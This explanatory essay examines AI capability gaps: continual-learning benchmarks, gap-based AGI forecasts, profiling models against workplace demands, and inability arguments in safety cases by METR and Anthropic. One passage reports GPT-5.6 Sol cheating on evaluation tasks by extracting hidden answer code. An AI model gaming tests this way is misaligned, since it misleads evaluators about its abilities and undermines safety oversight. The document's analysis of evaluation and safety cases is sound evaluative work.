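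Self-distillation was less effective at replacing outdated facts, which the researchers tested with changes to Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO adapted best to those changes, although unreliable rewards could misdirect it. The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability. That is a reason to divide the gap into separate problems before funding research on it, because a project on forgetting might not help models replace outdated facts. The methods might also rank differently on frontier models than on a model with eight billion parameters.

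The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early October, published tests had not shown this, though a company could have unreleased results. Patel expects companies to release flawed early versions before any system learns the way a person does. If he is right, comparisons like that of Asawa and colleagues should show gradual improvement.

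### Forecasting by adding up gaps

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, used gaps to forecast when AI could do a particular job. The target was a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The forecasters started with RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering, and estimated when AI systems would saturate it. They then listed what would still separate such a system from the real job, including longer projects, larger bodies of code and work without ready-made feedback. They estimated a time for each gap and added the times together:

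T = T₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

T₀ is the date the benchmark saturates, and each g is the extra time needed to close one more gap. With this approach, the forecaster has to state why a perfect benchmark score would not be enough, and critics can dispute one entry at a time.

Adding up the most likely times would give a misleadingly early date. Suppose there are four gaps, each with a 70% chance of taking six months to close and a 30% chance of taking 30 months. The most likely times add up to two years, but the chance that all four gaps close quickly is 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and a single slow one extends the total to four years. The forecasters therefore used a range for each gap and combined the ranges by simulation. If separate teams could work on all four gaps at once, the total would be the time taken by the slowest, at most 30 months, so the estimates must not count the same months twice.

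Most of the time estimates in such a forecast are judgements. A critic who writes as titotal also objected in June 2025 that the supplement assumed, without good evidence, accelerating growth in the length of tasks AI could do. The list of gaps may also be incomplete, and it is hard to estimate how much time to allow for gaps that nobody has identified.

*Continual Learning* objects more broadly that any confident date for AGI is an illusion when an ability is at zero and has shown no progress, because there is no trend to extend. There is some reason to doubt that a zero means a long wait, since GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. But nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's zero when that improvement would come. Graded tests such as *Continual Learning Bench* should help more because they can measure partial progress, but a forecaster needs results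 from several generations of models.

How long one gap takes to close may also depend on when another closes. In a reply to Patel, an *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds on human-like online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. The co-author expected a superhuman coder in early 2028, which would speed up research on everything else. To fit about four years of ordinary progress into the rest of 2028, research would have to go more than four times as fast. And if an AI needs to learn on the job before it can replace an engineer at an AI company, the coder can't arrive until online learning is solved, so it can't help solve it.

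The writer had already moved their median date for an "intelligence explosion" to 2028, a year later than their estimate when writing *AI 2027*. In December 2025, the group behind the scenario published a new model that put the full automation of coding later, and it has kept revising its estimates since.

### Training on weaknesses and building missing tests

A developer can also use narrower gaps to choose training data. In the EvalTree study, Zeng and colleagues had a language model write new questions about the weak skills, and training on those questions worked better than training on general data.

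Weak skills offer more room for improvement. GPT-4o mini, for example, could gain twice as many percentage points on trigonometry as on combinations. The effect on the overall score depends on what share of the questions test the skill. If trigonometry made up 5% of the questions, a 20-point improvement would add only one point to the overall score. A developer whose customers are surveyors might still find that worthwhile.

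Some abilities lack good tests that would reveal a weakness. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to fill the five largest gaps in testing. Entrants designed tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and could try them on a range of frontier models. The prize fund was $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each ability and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entries closed on 16 April, and the organisers scheduled the results for 1 June.

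A contest is a cheap way to collect many ideas, but a month is little time to validate a test. Before anyone used even the best entries to set research priorities, those entries would need the human baselines that DeepMind's own protocol requires.

### Training for the test

Once developers know which gaps an evaluator will measure, they can raise the score without improving the ability. Suppose a company adds a database of old chats so its model can look up what a user discussed yesterday. The model would score higher on a typical question about memory storage, but it would be no better at learning from its mistakes.

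Training data can have the same effect. The *Continual Learning Exam* suggests using its tasks to train models as well as to test them. That may produce better models, but a later high score on the same tasks would be poor evidence that they had learned how to learn. EvalTree's result has a milder version of this problem, because the weaknesses were found and the improvement measured with different questions from the same benchmark.

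Developers can reduce the risk by using one set of tests to choose the training and another, written by different people in different formats, to judge the result. They should also repeat the test after the model has learned something else. GEPA's finance scores, for example, looked like a success until the biology stage. Keeping the second set private helps, but a determined company can still train on similar material, so independent evaluators need to replace the items periodically.

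### Publishing a list of gaps

A public list of what AI systems lack could also direct money and talent to abilities that make them more dangerous. Patel points out that copies of an AI could pool what they learn in different jobs, so a system with human-like continual learning might quickly become superintelligent without further algorithmic progress. Such a system would also be harder to evaluate. Transformer reports a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release. Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model.

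The main reply is that the companies already know about the gap, so publishing it tells them little and gives outsiders time to prepare. Khoja and Hiscott cite the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who all discussed memory or continual learning in August 2025, two months before their essay appeared. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume, which would leave less time to adapt alignment research that relies on frozen weights.

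This reply is a stronger defense of naming a gap than of publishing a good test for it. A test gives developers a score to improve and sometimes training data. A detailed public benchmark for persuasion or deception, for instance, could help someone build a more manipulative system. For abilities like these, evaluators can publish the results and a general description of the method, and share the test items only with people who need to check them.

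## Deciding which work to give the system

An organisation that uses an AI system today can't wait for researchers to close the system's gaps. If managers give the system work that needs an ability it lacks, they may discover the gap only when something goes wrong.

### Why predictable failure is easier to manage

Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system that fails in identifiable circumstances is easier to use than a stronger one that fails without warning. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month. One system gets the 100 handwritten invoices wrong and the rest right, so staff can process those 100 themselves and leave the other 900 alone. Another system gets only 40 wrong, but they look like all the others. Staff would have to check all 1,000 to find the 40 errors, and checking 100 at random would find about four.

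The better choice depends on the costs. If processing an invoice by hand costs £5, checking one costs £1 and an undetected error costs £20, the first system costs the company £500 a month. The second costs £1,000 if the company checks every invoice and £800 if it checks none. If an undetected error cost only £5, using the second system without checks would cost £200. Real failures are rarely so confined to one type of case, and Prunty and colleagues do not test their argument. But the argument explains why they wanted to predict where a system will fail as well as how often.

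### Profiling six systems

Their study, from August 2026, starts with 18 capabilities that employers usually take for granted in adults, including planning, spatial reasoning, language, understanding other people's minds and four kinds of memory. These differ from ADeLe's 18 scales, but the study rates test items the same way.

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated 19,535 items from existing benchmarks on how much of each capability each item required, from 0 to 5. Their ratings hardly correlated for two capabilities, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, which means remembering to do what you had planned. Without prospective memory, the profiles can't help an employer who wants a system to follow up on unpaid bills. The researchers then merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight because many items required the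 same ones together.

To estimate a system's levels, they used a formula between an average and a minimum:

z = α − ln[(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + … + e^(−mₙ)) / n]

Each margin m is the system's level in one capability minus the level the item demands, α is a constant, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If α is zero and a system exceeds one demand by 2 but falls short of another by 1, its chance of success is 41%. It would be 62% if the formula averaged the two margins and 27% if only the lower one counted.

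Nobody knows a real system's true capability levels, so Prunty and colleagues first tried the method on 20 simulated systems whose levels they had chosen. The average correlation between the true and estimated levels was 0.84, and the lowest for any capability was 0.76. When they used the estimates to decide which of two simulated systems suited a task better, they were right about 90% of the time. However, the simulated systems succeeded and failed according to the same formula that the researchers used to estimate their levels, so the check shows that the calculation works if the formula is right. They leave the question of whether real systems follow the formula to future work.

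They then profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). The levels in the table are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra point multiplies the underlying level by about 2.7.

| Capability | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.6 | 3.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3, o4-mini |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 2.6, GPT-5 nano | 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
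| Language | 4.0 | 2.2, GPT-5 nano | 5.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.7 | 2.2, GPT-4o mini | 5.1, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 3.2 | 2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5, GPT-5 nano |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 | 0.0, GPT-4o mini | 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Instrumental reasoning (how objects and actions bring about results) | 1.2 | −0.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1, GPT-4o mini |
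| Object permanence (knowing that things out of sight still exist and matter) | 0.3 | −0.3, GPT-5 nano | 1.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The systems were strongest in factual memory, social cognition and language, and weakest in object permanence, instrumental reasoning and planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest advantage was in planning, where the next best system reached only 2.4.

We can't call the low levels capability gaps, because the study did not test people on the same items. Prunty and colleagues also do not assume that level 4 in one capability is as demanding as level 4 in another, so some of the difference between the strongest and weakest capabilities may come from the rating guides.

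Some individual results also look doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest estimate for object permanence even though it answered the fewest items correctly (44.8%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest for episodic memory even though it answered the most (73.3%). Most items require several capabilities, so the estimates depend heavily on how the formula attributes each failure, though these results could also reflect real differences between the models.

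### Matching the systems to the work

To find out what the work requires, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six fields:

- warehousing and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- numerical work, data and programming
- administration and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Of the 539 responses, 410 passed quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as research or managing people. For each activity, they then imagined equipping a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most.

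The averages of these points become weights, w, which add up to 1. On the logarithmic scale, a system's *suitability* for an activity is the weighted average of its levels, c:

log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Take the travel company that wants a system to handle complaints by phone. Suppose its employees give language a weight of 0.5, planning 0.3 and object permanence 0.2, since a refund that nobody has mentioned today may still be in progress. System A has levels of 5, 4 and 0, and system B has 3.5 in all three. Their scores are

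A: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.7

B: 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 3.5

System A looks slightly better, but if a typical complaint requires object permanence at level 2, A is two levels short and will often fail, while B has 1.5 levels to spare. The score can't show this because the weights reflect how important a capability is relative to others, not how much of it the work requires. Prunty and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their survey method, and say the scores can rank systems but don't give the chance that a system will succeed.

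The company could use a stricter average, such as the harmonic mean of the underlying levels, which lowers A's score to about 1.6 on the logarithmic scale and leaves B's at 3.5. This ranks B above A, which is the safer order, but it doesn't show that B is good enough. If the complaints required planning at level 4, B would fall short as well.

The scores can be misleading if they are treated as final judgments of what a system can do. For example, one of the 18 activities is "tool use", which means working with physical tools or machines by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores at least 4.1 for it, above the six systems' average of 3.5 for administrative work, although a language model cannot physically handle tools.

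Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Employees gave most of the weight to the same few capabilities (planning, language, and factual, working and procedural memory) regardless of the activity, so the order of the systems hardly changed. The study is therefore more useful for choosing a system than for choosing its tasks. Average suitability across the six systems was highest for administration, research and communication, and lowest for tool use and long-term planning.

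The researchers also analysed 35 responses from one company. Communication and research seemed the best opportunities there. Problem solving and computer use were important activities, but many of the systems were less suitable for them. However, the researchers drew the line between suitable and unsuitable at the median activity, so about half the activities would have counted as suitable even if the systems were bad at all of them.

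Object permanence was the systems' weakest capability, but it had little effect on their scores because employees rarely chose it. They may have overlooked it because people rely on it without noticing. This is worrying in a method meant to find hidden weaknesses, and asking more employees would not fix it.

The test items were also mostly text, with little coverage of vision, long projects or the use of software tools. Prunty and colleagues tested models on their own, but a company may buy a model with extra components, such as a program that keeps track of things in the background, that make up for a weakness. Employees described what the work demands of a person, but a system may do it differently, as when it writes code by recognising patterns where a programmer would plan.

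Prunty and colleagues would like to rate the demands of workplace tasks on the same scales as the test items. They consider this impractical for a whole organisation, but a company could do it for a sample of cases from one job. It should then look for a system whose abilities clearly exceed those demands. In the basic formula of item response theory, with the discrimination parameter a set to 2, a system's ability must be about 1.5 levels above an item's difficulty for it to succeed 95% of the time.

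### How well people guess where the gaps are

According to Prunty and colleagues, few organisations assess suitability systematically, and most rely on judgement and informal trials. There is good evidence that even skilled people can misjudge where a system will fail.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half were given 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, work that suited GPT-4. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those who did not.

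The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer, but the spreadsheet seemed sufficient on its own. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with only GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received materials on how to use it well. The difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance, since its standard error is about six points, but the drop from working without AI is too large for chance to explain.

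The consultants who used AI also wrote answers that graders found more coherent, although more of their recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it read could have preferred the worse advice.

The drop does not show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, by one of the researchers, says finding such a task was difficult. Newer models might well solve it. Still, many of these capable people, working in their own field, failed to notice that the system had led them to the wrong answer.

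Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such expectations. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

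For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered did not change people's estimates for the other. When people did generalise, they did so in fairly consistent ways, which sometimes misled them. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation. This made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

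A more capable system can produce worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. If users realise that the first system is limited to arithmetic, they give it only the 100 arithmetic questions and it gets them all right. If they assume that the second can do any mathematics, they give it all 300 and it gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong.

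To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is how likely people think the model is to answer correctly, and α is how much more it matters to doubt wrong answers than to trust right ones. The researchers averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. With α = 99, which represents someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 had the worst score.

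The second result is weaker than it sounds because the scores differed little. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392, based on 500 pairs of questions. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the survey answers, and nobody was actually deciding where to use an AI system.

Research from 2026 addresses related questions but doesn't repeat either experiment. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which used controlled simulations, reports that expectations formed on one task carried over to others. Someone impressed by a system's writing may therefore trust its facts or plans too much. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, and that those who see it fail early later underestimate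 it. An organisation that relies on first impressions could give the system work it can't do and withhold work it could do well.

People are also poor at predicting when they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day it would be two days after Monday. When given the tasks, 54% used it for the first and more than 21% for the second. Managers who want to know which tasks the system is doing should therefore look at usage records, not just ask the staff.

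### Turning the profile into precautions

Suppose the travel company tests its system and finds that it speaks well and states the company's rules correctly, but loses track of refunds in progress and confidently gives wrong answers. The company can still safely give it a good deal of work.

The company should withhold a task if it needs one of the weak abilities, a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and nobody would notice the mistake in time. One such task is cancelling a booking with a disputed refund. Removing the system's permission to cancel bookings is safer than telling staff not to use it for that, since people don't reliably predict when they will turn to AI. The company could also make the task easier by giving the system a list of open refunds at the start of each call. It would then need to retest the system with the list, because the original profile describes the system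 without it.

A person should check the system's work when errors are serious but a careful reader could spot them, as with a letter that offers compensation. Checkers may miss some errors, so the company can measure how many they catch by mixing 50 letters with known errors into their work. If they catch 40, and the system makes 50 errors in every 1,000 letters, about ten of those errors will still reach customers. The planted errors should resemble the system's own, which may be much better written than a typical human mistake.

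Handing a call to a person requires a warning sign that appears before the system acts. An open refund on the account or a mention of an earlier call would work, because ordinary software can detect either one. The system could also hand over calls when its stated confidence is low, but it gives wrong answers with high confidence, so this rule would miss many of the calls that matter. A different system's stated confidence might be more reliable, but the company would need to compare it with that system's actual success rate.

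Before relying on any of these rules, the company should run a pilot. Burnell and colleagues caution that cognitive tests complement tests of the actual workflow but don't replace them. Cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails, and workflow tests can inform the decision to use it. Prunty and colleagues similarly compare their scores to a shortlist of job candidates, who would still have a probationary period.

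The profile can help the company design the pilot. Ordinary calls may include few disputed refunds, so the company should add more of them and report the results separately. The pilot also needs enough cases. If the system handles 300 complaints without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be 1%, because a system with that rate would do the same about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 complaints without a serious error.

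During the pilot, staff should keep responsibility for the outcome and record what the system got wrong. Asking users whether they liked the system is a poor substitute for this record. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants rated themselves before and after using a chatbot to generate images. The paper concludes that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the system's performance.

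A profile applies only to the version of the system tested. Gemini 3 Flash answered 68.4% of Prunty and colleagues' items correctly, compared with 44.8% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its estimated level for object permanence was lower, at 0.1 compared with 1.6. The statistical method may explain that drop, but a company that depended on the ability would want to find out before switching. It should also retest after changing the harness (the instructions, tools or memory around the model), since a new harness can change the results as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

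The employees' ratings describe the work, so the evaluator can reuse them until the work changes. The new version's levels are harder to compare with the old ones, because in this method a system's overall level depends on which other systems are in the analysis. Prunty and colleagues advise against comparing levels from separate analyses, so the evaluator should analyse the old and new versions together.

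The company can also keep a fixed set of real cases and run them again before each update. Suppose the old version handled 90 out of 100 correctly and the new one handles 95. The new version may have corrected eight of the old version's mistakes and made three new ones, so the company should look at each of the three. If one involves a kind of complaint that staff stopped checking because the old version always got it right, they need to start checking it again before the update goes live.

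## Arguing that a danger is out of reach because an ability is missing

A developer worried about misuse may welcome a gap that a travel company would have to work around, because a system that can't plan can't cause a harm that depends on its planning. Companies and outside evaluators now use inability arguments like this one to assess the most capable models.

An inability argument is usually part of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even without locks or guards. A system may later gain the missing ability, as an infant learns to walk, so the argument needs an expiry date.

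### The steps of the argument

Clymer and colleagues describe the general form of this argument, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works it out in detail for cyberattacks. The argument has five steps when applied to a capability profile.

1. Describe the harm. Goemans and colleagues specify an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without technical expertise who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
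2. List the routes to the harm and the abilities that each route requires.
3. Choose *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run but need the same abilities as the dangerous ones.
4. Show that the system fails these tasks even when testers do their best to bring out its abilities.
5. State how far short the system falls, and set a date for testing it again.

Suppose thieves want to use an AI system to take money from a company. They could have it break into the payment software over several weeks, or phone the accounts department and pose as a supplier. A system that forgets everything between sessions may be unable to do the first, but a ten-minute phone call doesn't require memory of earlier sessions. The gap in memory protects the company only if the system also lacks something the call requires, such as convincing speech. The argument that a danger is out of reach works only if every route to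 it requires at least one ability that the system lacks at the level needed, though a single missing ability is enough if all the routes require it.

A proxy task should be easier than causing the harm itself. If a system can't find a flaw in a small practice program, it probably can't find one in a well-defended network. Success on the practice program doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, but the developer then can't argue that the harm is out of reach until someone writes a harder task that the system fails. More realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on networks, make failure more informative.

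Goemans and colleagues set the threshold by comparing people at different skill levels. If a non-expert with the AI system does as well as a cybersecurity apprentice who has only a search engine, the system has raised the non-expert to a higher threat level. They suggest starting with the least sophisticated harms, since a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with more advanced ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. A system with uneven abilities might fail at a simple attack and succeed at an advanced one, so testers should try some harder cases too.

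They also need many attempts. Fifty failures in a row don't rule out a true success rate of 6%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

### How long the margin lasts

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, offers one way to put a date on a gap. If horizons double at a steady rate, the time left is

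time left = doubling time × log₂(required length / current horizon)

If a harm requires tasks that take a skilled human 32 hours, and a system has a horizon of 4 hours, the horizon must grow eightfold, which is three doublings. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months, and the average for 2019–2025 was about seven months. The first row of the table gives the time left at each rate, and the other two rows allow for errors in the starting figures.

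| Assumption | Doublings left | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 4 hours, harm needs 32 | 3.0 | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Horizon really 8.6 hours | 1.9 | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| Horizon really 8.6 hours, and harm needs only 16 | 0.9 | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The figure of 8.6 hours reflects a realistic measurement error. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about 2.16 times the estimate, and multiplying 4 hours by the same ratio gives roughly 8.6. The last row adds an error in estimating how long the harmful task takes, which experts can easily make because nobody can safely time it. Together, the two errors reduce nine months to less than three.

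Even the doubling time depends on the test. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days over the same period instead of 89, which would extend the nine months to almost eleven. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

METR also trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, well below the 32-hour threshold. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or longer. A developer who waits for a reliable measurement of 32 hours may never get one. It would be safer to abandon the argument at 16 hours, which leaves two doublings, or about six months at the fastest rate.

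The 50% success rate is another choice that may not suit a safety argument. An employer would want a system to succeed more often, but an attacker who can try again may accept a lower rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If its success declined at the same rate for longer tasks, it would complete about a quarter of those that take 32 hours. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the tasks METR used, and repeated attempts at one task may all fail for the same reason. But a horizon of about five hours doesn't mean that a 32-hour task is impossible.

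The calculation also assumes that progress on software tasks carries over to the abilities needed to cause the harm, which is more plausible for cyberattacks than for laboratory work. It assumes steady progress too, although a new training method could produce a full doubling at once. The result is therefore better for deciding when to retest than for predicting when the danger will arrive. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it expected to publish such reports every three to six months. That would be often enough for the first row of the table, but not for the last row at the fastest rate.

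### Automated AI research

One danger companies assess this way is that AI will take over AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

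METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from automated R&D was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a survey asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five people initially chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but points out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result.

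METR also questions whether the danger requires the missing ability. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, research could still accelerate enormously. A model that can't completely replace a researcher could therefore still be dangerous.

Evidence from outside the report persuaded METR. This included METR's own tests and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a risky field of science. Public use is reassuring about a released model, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release one.

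In June, METR (2026) again had to rely on indirect evidence when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated on the software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. If a harm requires 32-hour tasks, the horizon would still have to double one and a half times under the lowest estimate, while the other two estimates already exceed 32 hours.

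METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring legitimate work. It is less cautious in a safety argument, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. Finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is also a useful skill for an attacker.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

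Comparing a model with its predecessors is reasonable when direct measurements fail, but small improvements add up. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. Seven months later, even the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about four times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, although METR had changed its tasks in between. Evaluators should therefore also compare each model with the abilities the harm requires, which don't change when a new model comes out.

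Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 55.8% on an internal test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic (2026) thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. It has also seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and says METR's testing was consistent with its conclusions.

Measuring the pace of progress partly answers METR's objection, because it would detect research speeding up without full automation. But by the time Anthropic observes a sustained doubling, the acceleration has already happened. METR had recommended tracking earlier signs, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. The 55.8% score might give some warning if Anthropic published it for every model, though the 85% mark is the company's own estimate.

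A general verdict in words makes it hard to see whether a gap is closing. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and it used the same words about Opus 5.5 two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with similar research abilities to Opus 5.5, includes a section on how the model falls short of human researchers. Describing specific shortcomings is more useful, because evaluators can test whether the next model still has them.

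### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In its summary for Mythos 5.1, the company says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It assumes that its leading models do, and uses safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. This is sensible. An inability argument should fail when the evidence is unclear, because the developer is the one claiming that the system can't cause harm.

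The judgement on CB-2 still rests on missing abilities. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 for dangerous capabilities found that it struggled to come up with new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

Some of these weaknesses are more reassuring than others. Better instructions or access to complete papers might stop the model from relying on abstracts. Unnoticed errors would hinder a novice much more than a specialist, who would catch them. The difficulty with new ideas is probably the strongest barrier, since neither better inputs nor a specialist's checking would remove it. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it restricts what Opus 5.5 will do in some areas of biology even though it considers the model below the threshold.

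For smaller models, Anthropic argues partly that if Opus 5.5 is below a threshold, a model that is weaker on most tests should be below it too. But such a model can still be stronger at a particular task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, outperformed Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still had grounds for its conclusion, because Haiku 5.5 then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Because of such exceptions, a developer should check the particular ability that the argument depends on, even in a model that is weaker overall.

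Tests of a model alone can also overstate the danger, because a novice still has to turn its advice into laboratory work. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models helped novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were randomly assigned to work with language models or with only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

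This was the largest public trial of its kind; many earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. The result is good evidence that an AI model can score highly on benchmarks without making the novices who use it competent in the laboratory.

It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The percentages represent 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. With so few successes, the 95% range for the effect of having a language model is roughly nine percentage points worse to six points better. An improvement of six points would nearly double the success rate.

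The trial is also weak evidence about current models. It tested models from mid-2025, and the 15 months since amount to two to five doublings at the rates in the table above. Those rates are for software, so help with laboratory work may have improved faster or more slowly. People may also have become better at asking models for help. No comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published, and a developer who wanted to use this result in a safety case for such a model would have to repeat the experiment.

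### How a real gap can fail to protect anyone

Testers may overlook a route. Clymer and colleagues accept that no team will think of everything, and ask developers to show that their testers are about as good at finding routes as the people who might misuse the system. Developers will find this hard to show without knowing who those people are and what resources they have. The system itself may also find a route that the testers didn't consider.

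Goemans and colleagues treat new kinds of cyberattack separately because nobody can list them in advance. They propose monitoring the system after release, with written procedures for revising the safety case and taking the system offline in an emergency. They admit that harm could happen before anyone notices it, and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Nobody can effectively withdraw an open model, because people will have copied it.

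A skilled person can supply the missing ability. If a system writes good code but plans badly, a person who plans well can divide the work into short pieces and give them to the system one at a time. Together they can complete a much longer project, even though the system's own time horizon hasn't changed. An inability argument should specify which people it covers, because a gap that stops a novice from causing harm may give no protection against an expert who wants to work faster.

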